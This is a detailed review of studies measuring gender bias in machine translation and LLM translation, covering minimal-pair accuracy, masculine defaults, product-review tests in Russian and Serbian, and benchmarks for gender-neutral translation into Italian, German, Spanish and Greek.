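A system that always writes the masculine gets the "he" sentence right and the "she" sentence wrong in every pair, so its Minimal Pair Accuracy is zero. A system that follows stereotypes also gets one sentence right in each pair, so it scores zero too. Tossing a coin for each sentence would get both right in 25% of pairs.

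Manna and colleagues tested three open NMT models on translation from English into Italian. OPUS-MT scored 42.6% on ordinary accuracy but 6.1% on Minimal Pair Accuracy. NLLB-200 scored 57.0% and 30.2%, and mBART 60.9% and 38.5%.

OPUS-MT's results show how the two measures can be so far apart. In the pairs about occupations that women dominate, it got the "she" sentence right 34.1% of the time and the "he" sentence right 59.1% of the time, but it got both right in only about 10% of those pairs. In most pairs, then, the model seems to have given the job the same gender whichever pronoun the sentence contained.

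Between 62% and 82% of the pairs that the models got right were about jobs that women dominate. The models could translate "librarian" as masculine when the pronoun was masculine, but they rarely translated "mechanic" as feminine when the pronoun was feminine, and none of the three ever produced *la meccanica*. A masculine default would produce this pattern. The models usually get the "he" sentence right, so getting the pair right depends on whether they can produce the feminine form, which is more common in their training data for librarians than for mechanics.

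In March 2026 Manna and colleagues applied the same test to three LLMs that share a size and design. Llama2 is a general model. TowerBase is Llama2 after further training on text in several languages, including parallel text. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which is training on examples of instructions and good responses, here mostly for translation tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | Right when the source has "he" | Right when the source has "she" | Minimal Pair Accuracy |
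|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 48.9% | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% |

Llama2's accuracy is two points above that of a system that always uses the masculine, and its Minimal Pair Accuracy is half what random guessing would achieve. TowerBase, which was trained on more translation text, is no better than Llama2. Instruction tuning nearly tripled the share of correct pairs. TowerInstruct gave far more women the correct gender but fewer men, so losses on men offset part of the gain on women. This is not visible in ordinary accuracy, which combines the two. The pairs it got right were split almost evenly between male-dominated and female-dominated jobs.

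### Following a cue and guessing without one

To see what the models do without a gender cue, the same researchers used the "they" sentences described earlier. They call the split between masculine and feminine job titles Prior Bias, and leave out translations in which the software detected no gender. Llama2 used the masculine in 85.3% of the remaining translations, TowerBase in 85.6% and TowerInstruct in 75.2%. Manna and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning made the model better at using context and weakened its masculine default.

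In November 2026 Manna and colleagues repeated the test with four target languages (Italian, Spanish, French and German) and a second family of models. That family includes the base model Gemma2 and two versions of it that different teams tuned for translation, GemmaX2 and TowerPlus.

| Model | Minimal Pair Accuracy, four languages | Masculine when the source has "they" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2 (base) | 12.9–20.4% | 81.4–87.3% |
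| TowerInstruct (tuned Llama2) | 33.3–46.5% | 73.3–77.7% |
| Gemma2 (base) | 10.2–23.9% | 83.7–87.4% |
| GemmaX2 (tuned Gemma2) | 43.2–72.2% | 69.1–78.1% |
| TowerPlus (tuned Gemma2) | 64.3–87.0% | 89.1–92.8% |

All three tuned models respond to the pronoun much better than their base models do. However, GemmaX2's defaults became less masculine than Gemma2's in every language, while TowerPlus's became more masculine. In Spanish the masculine share was 87.4% for Gemma2, 73.4% for GemmaX2 and 92.8% for TowerPlus.

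These results are compatible because Minimal Pair Accuracy covers sentences with "he" or "she", while the masculine share covers sentences with neither. A system that followed every pronoun and wrote the masculine whenever there was none would score 100% on both. A system that chose genders at random would have an even default but get three pairs in four wrong. TowerPlus is close to the first system. When the same team switched off small parts of the tuned models, feminine forms often turned masculine and the reverse seldom happened, which fits this picture.

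The March and November papers therefore differ because they tested different models. In March the team tested only one tuned family, in which better use of cues coincided with a weaker default. The November data confirm that result for TowerInstruct but show that it is not a general effect of tuning. The base model does not determine the outcome either, since GemmaX2 and TowerPlus started from the same one.

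That leaves the tuning, particularly the texts used for it. A model tuned on translations learns to imitate human translators, who follow the gender when the source specifies it and often use the generic masculine when it doesn't. Close imitation could therefore improve results on the pairs and also strengthen the masculine default. Manna and colleagues did not test this explanation, and other differences between the two tuning recipes could be responsible.

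Someone translating a biography full of "she" into Spanish would do better with TowerPlus than with GemmaX2. But for a staff directory or job advertisement with no pronouns to indicate gender, TowerPlus would produce even more masculine forms than GemmaX2.

All five models had lower Minimal Pair Accuracy in Italian and French than in Spanish and German, but this may be due more to the test than to the models. Italian and French shorten the article to *l'* before a vowel whatever the gender, so *l'analista* could be a man or a woman, and the translation does not show whether the system understood the pronoun.

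### Stronger and weaker cues

The pronouns in WinoMT are a fairly weak signal, because a system has to work out whom they refer to. Stanovsky and colleagues added a second signal by putting "pretty" before the nouns for women and "handsome" before the nouns for men, then ran the set through Google Translate again. Accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish, from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian and from 38.4% to 42.9% in Ukrainian. In one sentence about a female baker, Google had written the masculine *el panadero* and then referred to the same person as *ella* ("she"). When the baker became a "pretty baker", the translation had *la panadera bonita*. This is useless as a remedy, since whoever adds the adjective must already know the person's gender, but it shows that an adjective based on a stereotype about looks could correct the gender when the pronoun alone had not.

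Troles and Schmid (2021) developed this idea into a separate challenge set, WiBeMT, with more than 70,000 sentences that contain adjectives and verbs associated with men or with women. They tested DeepL, Google Translate and Microsoft Translator. Adjectives strongly affected the gender of the translated occupation, and verbs affected it less.

*Mitigating Gender Bias in English-Ukrainian Machine Translation Models* (Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica, 2026) used names as the gender cue, in sentences such as "Tom is a [occupation]" and "Anne is a [occupation]" with 81 occupations. It tested OPUS-MT and mBART, each unmodified and with each of two attempted remedies. Averaged over the six set-ups, about 94% of translations had the right gender for Tom and 41% for Anne. When Anne was described as "an experienced [occupation]", the figure was 38%.

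These sentences mention only one person, so the errors cannot come from confusing one person with another. However, some readers may not consider all of them errors. Ukrainian commonly uses masculine titles for women in many professions, but *Anna – likar* ("Anna is a doctor", with the masculine noun) was counted as wrong here.

The strongest cue to a person's gender is a noun that marks it. German job titles usually do, so a system that gets the gender wrong has failed to use information in the word it is translating. To compare GPT-4o-mini with commercial services, Kappl built WinoMTDE, a German counterpart to WinoMT with 288 sentences, balanced by gender and by stereotypes drawn from German labour statistics.

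Xu, Mendes and Hsu (GITT workshop, 2026) compared several kinds of gender cue in one experiment, using a Chinese challenge set. Chinese job titles have no gender, and the pronouns for "he" and "she" sound the same but are written differently. The researchers put 45 occupations into 11 sentence patterns. In February and March 2026, two commercial NMT services and six LLMs translated the 495 sentences into European Portuguese. The researchers labelled the results using word lists and checked them by hand.

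Every system always got the gender right when the source had the word for "male" or "female" directly before the job title, or when it followed the pattern "She is a meticulous [occupation]". Systems differed when the pronoun and the job title were in separate clauses, whether the job title came first, as in "I recently got acquainted with a lawyer, and she is very meticulous", or second, as in "Because she demonstrates such meticulousness, everyone trusts this lawyer so much".

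| System | No cue: masculine | Job title first, "he" right | Job title first, "she" right | Pronoun first, "he" right | Pronoun first, "she" right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 82.2% | 77.8% | 28.9% | 100% | 80.0% |
| DeepL | 86.7% | 88.9% | 24.4% | 100% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.2% | 95.6% | 100% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.9% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 91.1% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
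| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 93.3% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 86.7% | 86.7% | 62.2% | 97.8% | 28.9% |
| Ministral (14 billion) | 77.8% | 80.0% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 48.9% |

Each percentage is based on 45 sentences, so one sentence is worth 2.2 points and small differences mean little, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. The sentences that put the job title first consist of the no-cue sentence, "I recently got acquainted with a lawyer", plus a clause that states the gender. DeepL translated the person as a woman in 6 of the 45 sentences without that clause and in 11 with it. Google Translate went from 8 to 13. The added clause therefore had little effect on how either service translated the job title. Both services used the pronoun well when it came first, so they could in principle connect it with the job title.

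GPT-5.2, Claude and Qwen treated "he" and "she" almost alike, with a slight advantage for "she", but they used the masculine for 82% to 91% of the people whose gender the source did not specify. TowerPlus showed the same pattern in another language pair, so these results are further evidence that a system can learn to follow gender cues without losing its masculine default.

### Why the tests disagree about LLMs

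On the Chinese test, the best LLMs have practically solved the problem of stated gender, but in the tests by Manna and colleagues, even the best tuned model got 13% to 36% of the pairs wrong. In *Gender Bias Evaluation in English-Portuguese Automated Translation Outputs*, Xu and Mendes (2026) also found frequent errors. They checked by hand the Portuguese translations of 120 anti-stereotypical WinoMT sentences, half about men and half about women. Google Translate got 67.5% of the job titles right, DeepL 58.3%, ChatGPT-4o 55.0% and DeepSeek-V3 51.7%.

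Here the odds that an LLM got the gender right were about half those of the commercial services, whereas in the Chinese test they were about twice the services' odds.

DeepSeek-V3 gave the pronouns the right gender in 116 of the 120 sentences but the job titles in only 62, so the two did not match in at least 54 sentences. This mismatch can change the meaning. If "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because she won the lottery" is translated with a male mechanic and a female clerk, a Portuguese reader will conclude that the clerk won.

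The results may disagree because the models are from different generations. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are older than GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, and the base models in the November paper date from 2023 and 2024. Llama 3.3, the oldest LLM in the Chinese test, made the most errors with "she" in the two-clause sentences. But newer models still make such mistakes. The ChatGPT translation that rendered a male housekeeper as *la governante* dates from July 2026.

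Model size could matter too. The models Manna and colleagues tested have 7 or 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), while Qwen3.5 has 397 billion. The two smallest LLMs of known size in the Chinese test, Ministral and Llama 3.3, both had trouble with "she". But size is not the whole explanation, because Llama 3.3 has five times as many parameters as Ministral and did worse with "she" in both two-clause patterns.

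Each sentence in the Chinese set contains one person, so any pronoun must refer to that person. WinoMT sentences contain two people, and the system has to work out which one the pronoun refers to before it can use it. The English–Portuguese sentences were also all anti-stereotypical, compared with about a third of the Chinese sentences that had a cue. A model that can use a pronoun but often attaches it to the wrong person, or follows the stereotype instead, would do well on the Chinese set and badly on WinoMT.

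Google Translate scored 67.5% on the difficult English sentences but 28.9% on a Chinese pattern with only one person in it. The most likely reason is the language pair. Far more English texts than Chinese ones have been translated into Portuguese, so the service has had more chance to learn how English pronouns affect Portuguese nouns. This difference would affect a dedicated translation system more than an LLM, which learns mostly from ordinary text.

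Scoring also accounts for some of the gap. Manna and colleagues used software that found no gender in about a tenth of the translations in the March test, and these were all counted as mistakes. The software cannot explain the poor results of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, because Xu and Mendes scored those by hand.

No two of these studies differ in only one of these respects, so the evidence does not show which matters most. Running GPT-5.2, Claude and Qwen on the WinoMT pairs, and TowerPlus on the Chinese sentences, would separate the effect of the model from that of the test. Adding a second person to the Chinese patterns would show how much the near-perfect scores depend on "she" having only one person to refer to.

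## Gender errors in real text

WinoMT's sentences average 14 words and together use fewer than 1,900 different words. Nearly all concern two workers and a pronoun, and people seldom need to translate anything like that. *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation* (Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky, 2021) warns that a system's training text contains little that resembles these sentences, so the system may fall back on defaults it would not use in ordinary prose. *Gender in Danger?* (Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020) adds that a few fixed constructions cover only a small part of the problem, because a system can also give adjectives and participles the wrong gender.

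Both teams therefore collected sentences that people had written or spoken for some other purpose. These are harder to score, because in a template the tester knows in advance which word to check, but in a sentence from a talk or an encyclopaedia the words that mark gender can appear anywhere.

### Scoring with a correct and a wrong reference

The usual solution is to compare two human translations that differ only in gender, called contrastive references. Any word that appears in only one of them must mark gender, so a program can find the words to check. *MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) is a test built this way from English Wikipedia sentences, with professional translations into eight languages.

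One of their sentences is "The librarian is then run over by a car in front of the library", and the sentence before it refers to the librarian as "he". The correct Spanish reference begins *El bibliotecario es luego atropellado por un auto*, and the wrong one begins *La bibliotecaria es luego atropellada por un auto*.

The program lists the words of the wrong reference and removes every word that the correct one also contains. Ignoring capital letters, *la* drops out too, because both versions mention *la biblioteca*. That leaves *bibliotecaria* and *atropellada*. If the system's translation contains either word, it counts as wrong:

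wrong if (*W*<sub>wrong</sub> \ *W*<sub>correct</sub>) ∩ *W*<sub>output</sub> ≠ ∅

Each *W* is the set of words in a text. The rule checks only for words of the wrong gender, so a translation with neither the right nor the wrong forms passes.

| Invented translation | Listed words it contains | Score | A reader's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| *El bibliotecario es atropellado por un auto* | none | correct | correct |
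| *La bibliotecaria es atropellada por un auto* | both | wrong | wrong |
| *Un auto atropella a la encargada de la biblioteca* ("the woman in charge of the library") | none | correct | wrong |
| *Un auto atropella a alguien* ("someone") | none | correct | loses the librarian |
| (blank) | none | correct | useless |

Currey and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can give the wrong result when a translation uses synonyms missing from the references. They compared its results with professional translators' judgements of three commercial systems and found F1 scores from 0.80 in Hindi to 0.89 in Spanish. Missing synonyms therefore matter little when systems translate closely, but they matter more when a system rephrases freely or has learned to avoid gendered words.

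Bentivogli and colleagues start from the reference translation in MuST-SHE, a test set from TED talks. They measure what share of the gendered words in the correct reference the system produced, then repeat the measurement with a wrong reference, in which the gender of those words is swapped. A blank translation scores zero, but a correct synonym also gets no credit. In their English–Italian results, about 40% of the expected words appeared in neither form, so the test doesn't measure whether the system got the gender right in those cases.

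### Cues in the text and cues in the voice

To build MuST-SHE, the researchers searched transcripts of TED talks for English words that need a gender in Italian or French, then checked the results by hand. The set has 1,062 segments for Italian and 1,074 for French, from 273 speakers. Two linguists independently wrote a deliberately wrong reference for each segment, and their versions differed in about 11% of cases, all because of oversights.

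The set separates cases where the words indicate the gender, as when a speaker says "she" or "mom", from cases where only the speaker's voice does. "I was born and brought up in Mumbai" is *Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai* if a woman says it and *Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai* if a man does, but the English transcript is the same for both.

Bentivogli and colleagues compared three ways of translating speech. The first transcribes the audio and then translates the text, which discards the voice. The second does the same but adds a label for the speaker's gender. The third translates directly from the audio. Each cell shows the share of expected Italian words that appeared in the right gender, then the share in the wrong one.

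| System | Voice only, woman | Voice only, man | Cue in text, woman | Cue in text, man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe, then translate | 15.9% / 34.5% | 40.0% / 12.0% | 48.9% / 15.7% | 51.2% / 10.8% |
| The same, with gender label | 43.0% / 10.4% | 48.5% / 2.9% | 46.9% / 15.5% | 51.7% / 9.6% |
| Direct from audio | 26.7% / 27.2% | 46.3% / 6.8% | 40.6% / 20.5% | 53.9% / 10.9% |

When the text contained a gender cue, the transcribing system was almost as accurate for women as for men. Without one, it used masculine forms for women twice as often as feminine forms. Most of its errors on women speaking about themselves therefore came from missing information, which the label supplied. The direct system got some gender information from the speaker's voice, but it still chose the correct gender for women no more than half the time.

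Ordinary BLEU scores would not have shown any of this. The label nearly tripled the share of correct feminine words in the voice-only segments, yet BLEU over the whole set fell from 24.1 to 23.8. The label also slightly worsened translations where speakers talked about somebody else, because in about half of those segments that person's gender differed from the speaker's.

MT-GenEval similarly separates cues in the sentence itself from cues in the one or two sentences before it. In 2022, professional translators judged three unnamed commercial systems on the second kind and found the gender right in 50.5% of sentences in Arabic and 61.3% in Hindi, the highest result. The set has equal numbers of men and women, so a system that ignored the earlier sentences would get about 50%.

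Currey and colleagues also trained their own models, and adding neighbouring sentences to the training data raised accuracy on this part of the test from 66.7% to 73.6% in German and by about three points in French and Russian. The 66.7% is higher than expected, because a model that sees one sentence at a time can't see the cue and should also get about 50%. Currey and colleagues suggest that other words in the sentence hint at the person's gender. The leniency of the automatic rule could also explain part of the difference.

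### Errors outside the gendered words

MT-GenEval has full reference translations, so it can also be used to test whether systems translate the rest of a sentence worse when the person is a woman. It contains 300 pairs of sentences that differ only in gender. One pair has a girl scarred by "dour nuns" in one sentence and a boy scarred by "dour monks" in the other.

The three commercial systems scored on average 9.6 BLEU points higher on the masculine versions. The gap was almost zero in Arabic and reached 15.3 points in Russian for one system. Wrongly gendered words explain some of this gap, since they lower the BLEU score of the feminine versions. But a German speaker who read the sentences with the largest and smallest gaps found real differences in parts unrelated to gender. One of the team's own models turned "I wanted my mother back" into a German sentence about taking care of her, while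 the version with a father became "I wanted my father", which is closer. The Basque test on real sentences found almost no such gap, but Basque rarely marks gender.

Multilingual HolisticBias (2023) asks the same question in many more languages, though its sentences are short and follow patterns, such as "My friend is a homemaker" in a masculine and a feminine version. Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the Shared Task on Machine Translation Gender Bias Evaluation*, made it into an open contest. Its Gender Equity Score combines BLASER, an automatic measure of meaning with a maximum of 5, and chrF, which measures overlap in characters:

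GES = 20 × average(BLASER<sub>m</sub>, BLASER<sub>f</sub>) / (1 + |chrF<sub>m</sub> − chrF<sub>f</sub>|)

The published results cover the task in which the two versions of a sentence differ only in gender. The larger of two NLLB models had a higher chrF for the masculine version in all 23 languages, with an average of 0.560, compared with 0.511 for the feminine version.

The score is a poor measure of gender equity because it depends mostly on translation quality. The model scored 82.4 in Spanish, with a gap of 0.107 between masculine and feminine, but only 73.9 in Belarusian, where the gap was 0.014 and the translations were worse. The same problem appears in the results for the contest's only entry, a translation LLM that its developers had edited to reduce bias. It scored below NLLB in Czech, German and Russian, although the two systems had nearly the same gaps.

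### A hundred thousand sentences, mostly about men

The BUG corpus of Levy and colleagues is the closest to WinoMT. The researchers wrote 14 grammatical patterns that tie a job title to a pronoun, such as an officer who distinguished "himself", and found 108,419 matching sentences in Wikipedia, medical abstracts and Covid-19 papers. People who checked 1,700 of them agreed with the assigned gender in 85% of cases. In a typical error, a physician respects "her autonomy" and the program labels the physician as a woman, although "her" refers to the patient.

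Three open NMT models translated BUG into eight languages with an average gender accuracy of 69.9%, compared with 47.6% in earlier work on templates. Real text did not make the task easier, however. Levy and colleagues explain that BUG has three times as many masculine pronouns as feminine ones, so a system that always used the masculine would score 76%. Only five of the 24 combinations of model and language scored higher.

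The imbalance also distorts ΔG, the difference in F1 between men and women. A system that tossed a coin for each person would have a ΔG of 0 on WinoMT but about 28 points on BUG, because random guessing gives a higher F1 for the more common class. The models' values ranged from 14.8 to 55.2, so the lower ones aren't evidence that the models treat women worse. ΔS, the stereotype gap, ranged from 12.4 to 24.3 points, much as on WinoMT. Men seem to be more common among the stereotypical sentences, which probably inflates ΔS too. Levy and colleagues released a balanced subset of 25,844 sentences that avoids the problem, but these scores come from the full corpus.

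All these scores are for systems from 2020 to 2024, most of them conventional NMT, and are weak evidence about the LLMs people now use. The best evidence about LLMs on real text comes from a different kind of test.

### Reviewers who write "I"

Occupation tests leave out the writer of the text, who is the person most likely to use a translation system. "I bought this" is *kupio sam ovo* in Serbian if the writer is a man and *kupila sam ovo* if she is a woman. The sentence has no job title for WinoMT's software to check, and the English "I" is never a gender cue. A system could therefore get every WinoMT sentence right and still use masculine forms for every woman who writes about herself.

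Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski (*GENDER1PERSON*, 2025) tested this with 1,000 English product reviews from Amazon, 100 from each of ten categories. They took the newest reviews from 2023 that had at least ten uses of "I" and no more than 250 words. Only 15 reviews state the writer's gender, 14 of them by women, and a few dozen more mention a husband or wife.

They ran the test through the test-suite track of the annual translation contest at the WMT conference. Researchers send in source texts, the organisers mix them with the contest's own, competing developers translate everything, and the researchers score the translations of their texts as they like (WMT, 2026). This lets a small team test every entry on the same material. In 2026, the track's eighth year, the organisers began to accept any language pair and to let researchers attach their own prompts.

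For GENDER1PERSON, 40 systems translated the reviews into Russian and 35 into Serbian. A program then found the participles and adjectives that refer to the writer and counted the masculine ones (*m*) and feminine ones (*f*). If (*m* − *f*) / (*m* + *f*) is above 0.4, the review is masculine, and if it is below −0.4, feminine. Anything between is mixed. The system's score is

100 × (masculine reviews − feminine reviews) / all reviews

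so −100 means that every writer became a woman and 100 that every writer became a man. Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski treat scores from −10 to 10 as balanced.

The average score was 33.8 in Russian and 39.0 in Serbian. In each language, seven systems were balanced and the rest leaned masculine. Five systems were balanced in both languages. The lowest score was −3.2. The table shows some of the systems.

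| System | Russian | Serbian |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 | −3.2 |
| Claude 4 | 20.4 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.3 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.4 | 34.5 |
| ONLINE-B (anonymous service) | 46.9 | 3.7 |
| ONLINE-G (anonymous service) | 2.3 | 86.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.0 | 62.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 90.9 | 86.1 |
| TranssionMT | 98.5 | 90.8 |

The program's labels look reliable. On a separate set of 100 reviews, more than 99% of the words it picked out referred to the writer. It missed about a quarter of such words in Russian and 5% in Serbian, but when people checked the labels for whole reviews, they found no errors caused by these misses.

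The scores by product category change the picture of the balanced systems.

| Category | All systems, Russian | All systems, Serbian | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 85.1 | 83.6 | 77 |
| Musical instruments | 84.5 | 82.5 | 74 |
| Automotive | 83.0 | 81.5 | 71 |
| Tools and home improvement | 63.2 | 60.9 | 33 |
| Sports and outdoors | 45.6 | 46.7 | 17 |
| Health and household | 21.9 | 26.9 | −31 |
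| Home and kitchen | 19.7 | 30.3 | −22 |
| Pet supplies | 5.5 | 19.0 | −52 |
| Baby products | −28.1 | −14.1 | −77 |
| Beauty and personal care | −42.7 | −27.6 | −73 |

Gemini's score of 1.7 is the average of ten scores, most of them far from zero. It translated most guitar reviewers as men and most shampoo reviewers as women, and these opposite tendencies happen to cancel out. Without the baby and beauty categories, its score would be about 21. Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski likewise conclude that the balance in all the balanced systems comes from the choice of products. These systems also follow stereotypes more strongly than the average system, at least for products that lean feminine. The better systems in the 2020 contest showed a similar trade-off.

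The masculine default looks weaker in the Russian reviews than in the Chinese job-title templates, although the comparison is loose because the languages and models differ. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated more than 80% of people as men in the Chinese sentences without a gender cue. In the Russian reviews, the older GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 did so for about 62% and 60% of the writers to whom the program assigned a gender. But in reviews of cars, instruments and games, the share across all Russian systems was about 93%, at least as skewed as the job-title results.

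In translated reviews, the writer's gender can also change midway, a fault that a single template sentence cannot expose. One Serbian translation uses the feminine for "I came across" an item online (*naišla sam*) and, later in the same sentence, the masculine for "I was completely interested" (*bio sam potpuno zainteresovan*). This is wrong whatever share of women one considers fair. The program marked 2.5% of the Russian reviews and 3.9% of the Serbian ones as mixed. These figures understate the problem because the example above, with five feminine words and two masculine ones (a proportion of −0.43), counts as feminine.

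### Whether emotional wording shifts the gender

If the product can affect the choice of gender, the tone of a review might too. Shushen Manakhimova and Ekaterina Lapshinova-Koltunski studied this for the 2026 GITT workshop, using an older set of 196 Amazon reviews with Russian translations by professionals, translation students and three LLMs.

The human translations also lean masculine, though less than those of the models that translated the same reviews. The professionals translated 88 reviewers as men and 36 as women, and avoided gender in nearly all the rest, which gives a score of about 27 by the GENDER1PERSON formula. The students score about 33, and GPT-4 scores 47.

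A classifier assigned emotions to the English reviews, and the researchers kept the two most likely emotions for each review. Psychologists have found that people associate certain emotions with women. Of these, only love appeared in enough reviews (27) to analyse. The table excludes translations with mixed or no gender.

| Translator | Feminine when the review expresses love | Feminine otherwise | *p* |
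|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 9 of 16 (56%) | 27 of 108 (25%) | 0.017 |
| Students | 9 of 16 (56%) | 18 of 102 (18%) | 0.002 |
| Llama | 8 of 17 (47%) | 16 of 108 (15%) | 0.005 |
| Mistral | 6 of 21 (29%) | 17 of 115 (15%) | 0.201 |
| GPT-4 | 5 of 20 (25%) | 16 of 114 (14%) | 0.313 |

No other emotion was associated with more feminine forms. The product category doesn't seem to explain the result, since only five of the 27 reviews were about beauty or home products, the categories that attracted feminine forms in this set. The researchers report no effect for GPT-4 and Mistral, but both differences are in the same direction as the others, and with about 20 reviews each, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

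The positive results are fragile too. If the professionals had translated one of their nine women as a man, their result would no longer have been significant at the 5% level. The emotion labels are also uncertain. When GPT-4o labelled the same reviews from a shorter list of emotions, its first choice matched the classifier's only 32% of the time.

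## Gender-neutral and non-binary references

Most of the tests so far score a translation as masculine or feminine. But when the source leaves a person's gender open, the translation can too. And when English "they" refers to a non-binary person, both masculine and feminine forms are wrong. Avoiding both forms in a language with grammatical gender takes some effort, and writers disagree about how to do it.

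### Ways to leave gender out

German has more gender-neutral options than most languages. The table shows how a writer could translate "The colleagues stick together", plus a sentence that uses a new pronoun for one person.

| Method | German sentence |
|---|---|
| Generic masculine | *Die Kollegen halten zusammen* |
| Both genders | *Die Kolleginnen und Kollegen halten zusammen* |
| Collective noun ("the teaching staff") | *Das Kollegium hält zusammen* |
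| Symbol inside the word (gender star) | *Die Kolleg\*innen halten zusammen* |
| New ending (*-ens*) | *Die Kollegens halten zusammen* |
| New pronoun (*dey*, from English "they") | *Dey hält zu uns* ("They stand by us") |

The collective noun *Kollegium* is ordinary German, and readers may not notice that the writer has avoided a gendered form. But it works only for groups, and it usually means the staff of a school, so it wouldn't suit colleagues in a bank. The gender star works for almost any job title, but in the singular the article needs one too, as in *ein\*e Kolleg\*in*. The *-ens* ending replaces the gendered endings, but many Germans have never seen it.

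Some Italians write a schwa in place of the gendered vowel, so that *tutti* ("everyone", masculine) becomes *tuttə*. French has the pronoun *iel*, a blend of *il* and *elle*, and several competing spellings for nouns, such as *enseignant.e*, *enseignant/e* and *enseignantE* for a teacher. *FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025) uses a dictionary of equivalent forms, compiled so that the test would not penalise a system for choosing a different convention.

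### Sentences that call for neutral wording

In 2023 Piergentili and colleagues released GeNTE, a set of 1,500 sentences from European Parliament debates that tests gender-neutral translation from English into Italian. Half of the sentences (Set-N) leave gender open and should be translated neutrally. The other half (Set-G) contain a gender cue such as "he" or "Mrs" and should be translated with gendered forms. A system that always uses the masculine or always neutralises therefore fails one half of the test.

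*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) extended the design to German, Spanish and Greek as mGeNTE, with 1,500 sentences per language. One Set-N sentence begins "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law". The original Italian translation uses the masculine *i pensionati*, and the neutral one uses *le persone in pensione* ("people in retirement"). In one Set-G sentence, a speaker trusts that "the Commissioner" will promise that "he" will be vigilant, so the masculine *il Commissario* is correct.

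Women were rare in the original sentences, so the researchers changed some references to men into references to women. They also rewrote sentences about several people so that each needs either gendered or neutral forms, but not both. Real sentences often mention both a named man and a group of people whose gender is unspecified, and the test leaves out this harder case.

Scoring is difficult because neutral wording has no standard form. When three professional translators neutralised the same 200 sentences in each language, all three agreed on the wording in only 9% to 15% of cases. A program that looks for particular words, like the one in MT-GenEval, would therefore mark many good translations as wrong. The first version of GeNTE used a classifier trained for Italian. mGeNTE uses GPT-4o, which picks out every phrase that refers to people, labels each as masculine, feminine or neutral,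 and labels the translation neutral only if all the phrases are. It ignores purely grammatical gender, so the feminine noun *persone* counts as neutral. Its labels matched human labels on 92% of 1,000 translations, from 89% in German and Greek to 96% in Spanish.

The researchers tested five open LLMs. Each model had to label the English sentence "gendered" or "neutral" and then translate it accordingly. The prompt explained the rule and gave four examples. Some versions added guidelines on neutral wording, an instruction to act as a specialist in neutral language, or both.

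The models labelled well, with average F1 scores from 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 to 0.94 for Llama 3.3 70B. They also consistently translated Set-G with the correct gender, but they did worse on Set-N in every language. Italian and Greek had the fewest correct neutral translations. This fits the models' generally weaker Greek, but their Italian was otherwise as good as their Spanish. Qwen 2.5 72B did best overall. Llama 3.3 70B came second in Spanish and Italian, and the much smaller Phi 4 came second in German and Greek. Both kinds of extra instruction helped, especially with the larger models. Without them, Llama 3.3 70B did no better than the small models.

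Models often labelled a sentence "neutral" and then translated it with masculine forms. In many combinations of model and language, fewer than half of the sentences labelled neutral were translated neutrally. To find out why, Savoldi and colleagues estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to Qwen's output. The label contributed about equally to neutral and gendered translations, so it does not explain the difference between them. The English sentence contributed little to the label, apart from words such as "he" and "her", and the model seems to label a sentence neutral whenever such words are missing. This shortcut almost always works on Set-N, which contains no such words by design, so the high labelling scores there are weak evidence of how a model would handle a gender cue in an earlier sentence.

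### Longer passages and instructions to be fair

*Glitter* (Pranav, Hackenbuchner and colleagues, 2025) is an English–German test of 909 passages of up to four sentences, some from Wikipedia and some that GPT-4o wrote and people edited. Each contains a plural noun such as "colleagues" or "musicians". About half the passages give no gender for the group. In the others, the same sentence or a neighbouring one makes clear that the group consists of women, of men or of people of all genders. Professional translators produced up to three German versions of each passage, one reworded, one with the gender star and one with *-ens* forms.

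The study covers five systems. The researchers hand-labelled the output of the two with the best general quality, the commercial Vesuvius and the open EuroLLM 9B. Each cell shows the percentages of masculine, feminine and neutral nouns.

| Group in the English passage | Vesuvius | EuroLLM 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No gender given | 84.3 / 3.6 / 7.8 | 84.3 / 3.4 / 6.6 |
| Women | 36.0 / 51.9 / 7.9 | 46.6 / 39.7 / 6.9 |
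| Men | 92.7 / 0.5 / 4.6 | 90.4 / 0.9 / 5.0 |
| All genders | 80.5 / 4.6 / 10.3 | 83.9 / 3.4 / 10.3 |

When a passage described a group as including women and non-binary people, both systems still used the masculine at least 80% of the time. The star and similar forms hardly ever appeared. The masculine was also more common when the cue came after the noun (79% for Vesuvius) than when it came before (63%). Pranav and colleagues attribute this to the position of the cue, but both figures combine passages about men, women and mixed groups, so a difference in the proportions of each could explain part of the gap.

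In a second experiment, the researchers asked EuroLLM, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B to use gender-fair language where appropriate. The prompts ranged from a bare instruction to a three-step process of translating, analysing the translation and revising it. GPT-4.1 classified the results. The table shows how often the models used a masculine or feminine noun in the Wikipedia passages that specify the group's gender.

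| Prompt | EuroLLM 9B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 81.7% | 21.6% | 15.1% |
| With examples | 73.4% | 36.7% | 15.5% |
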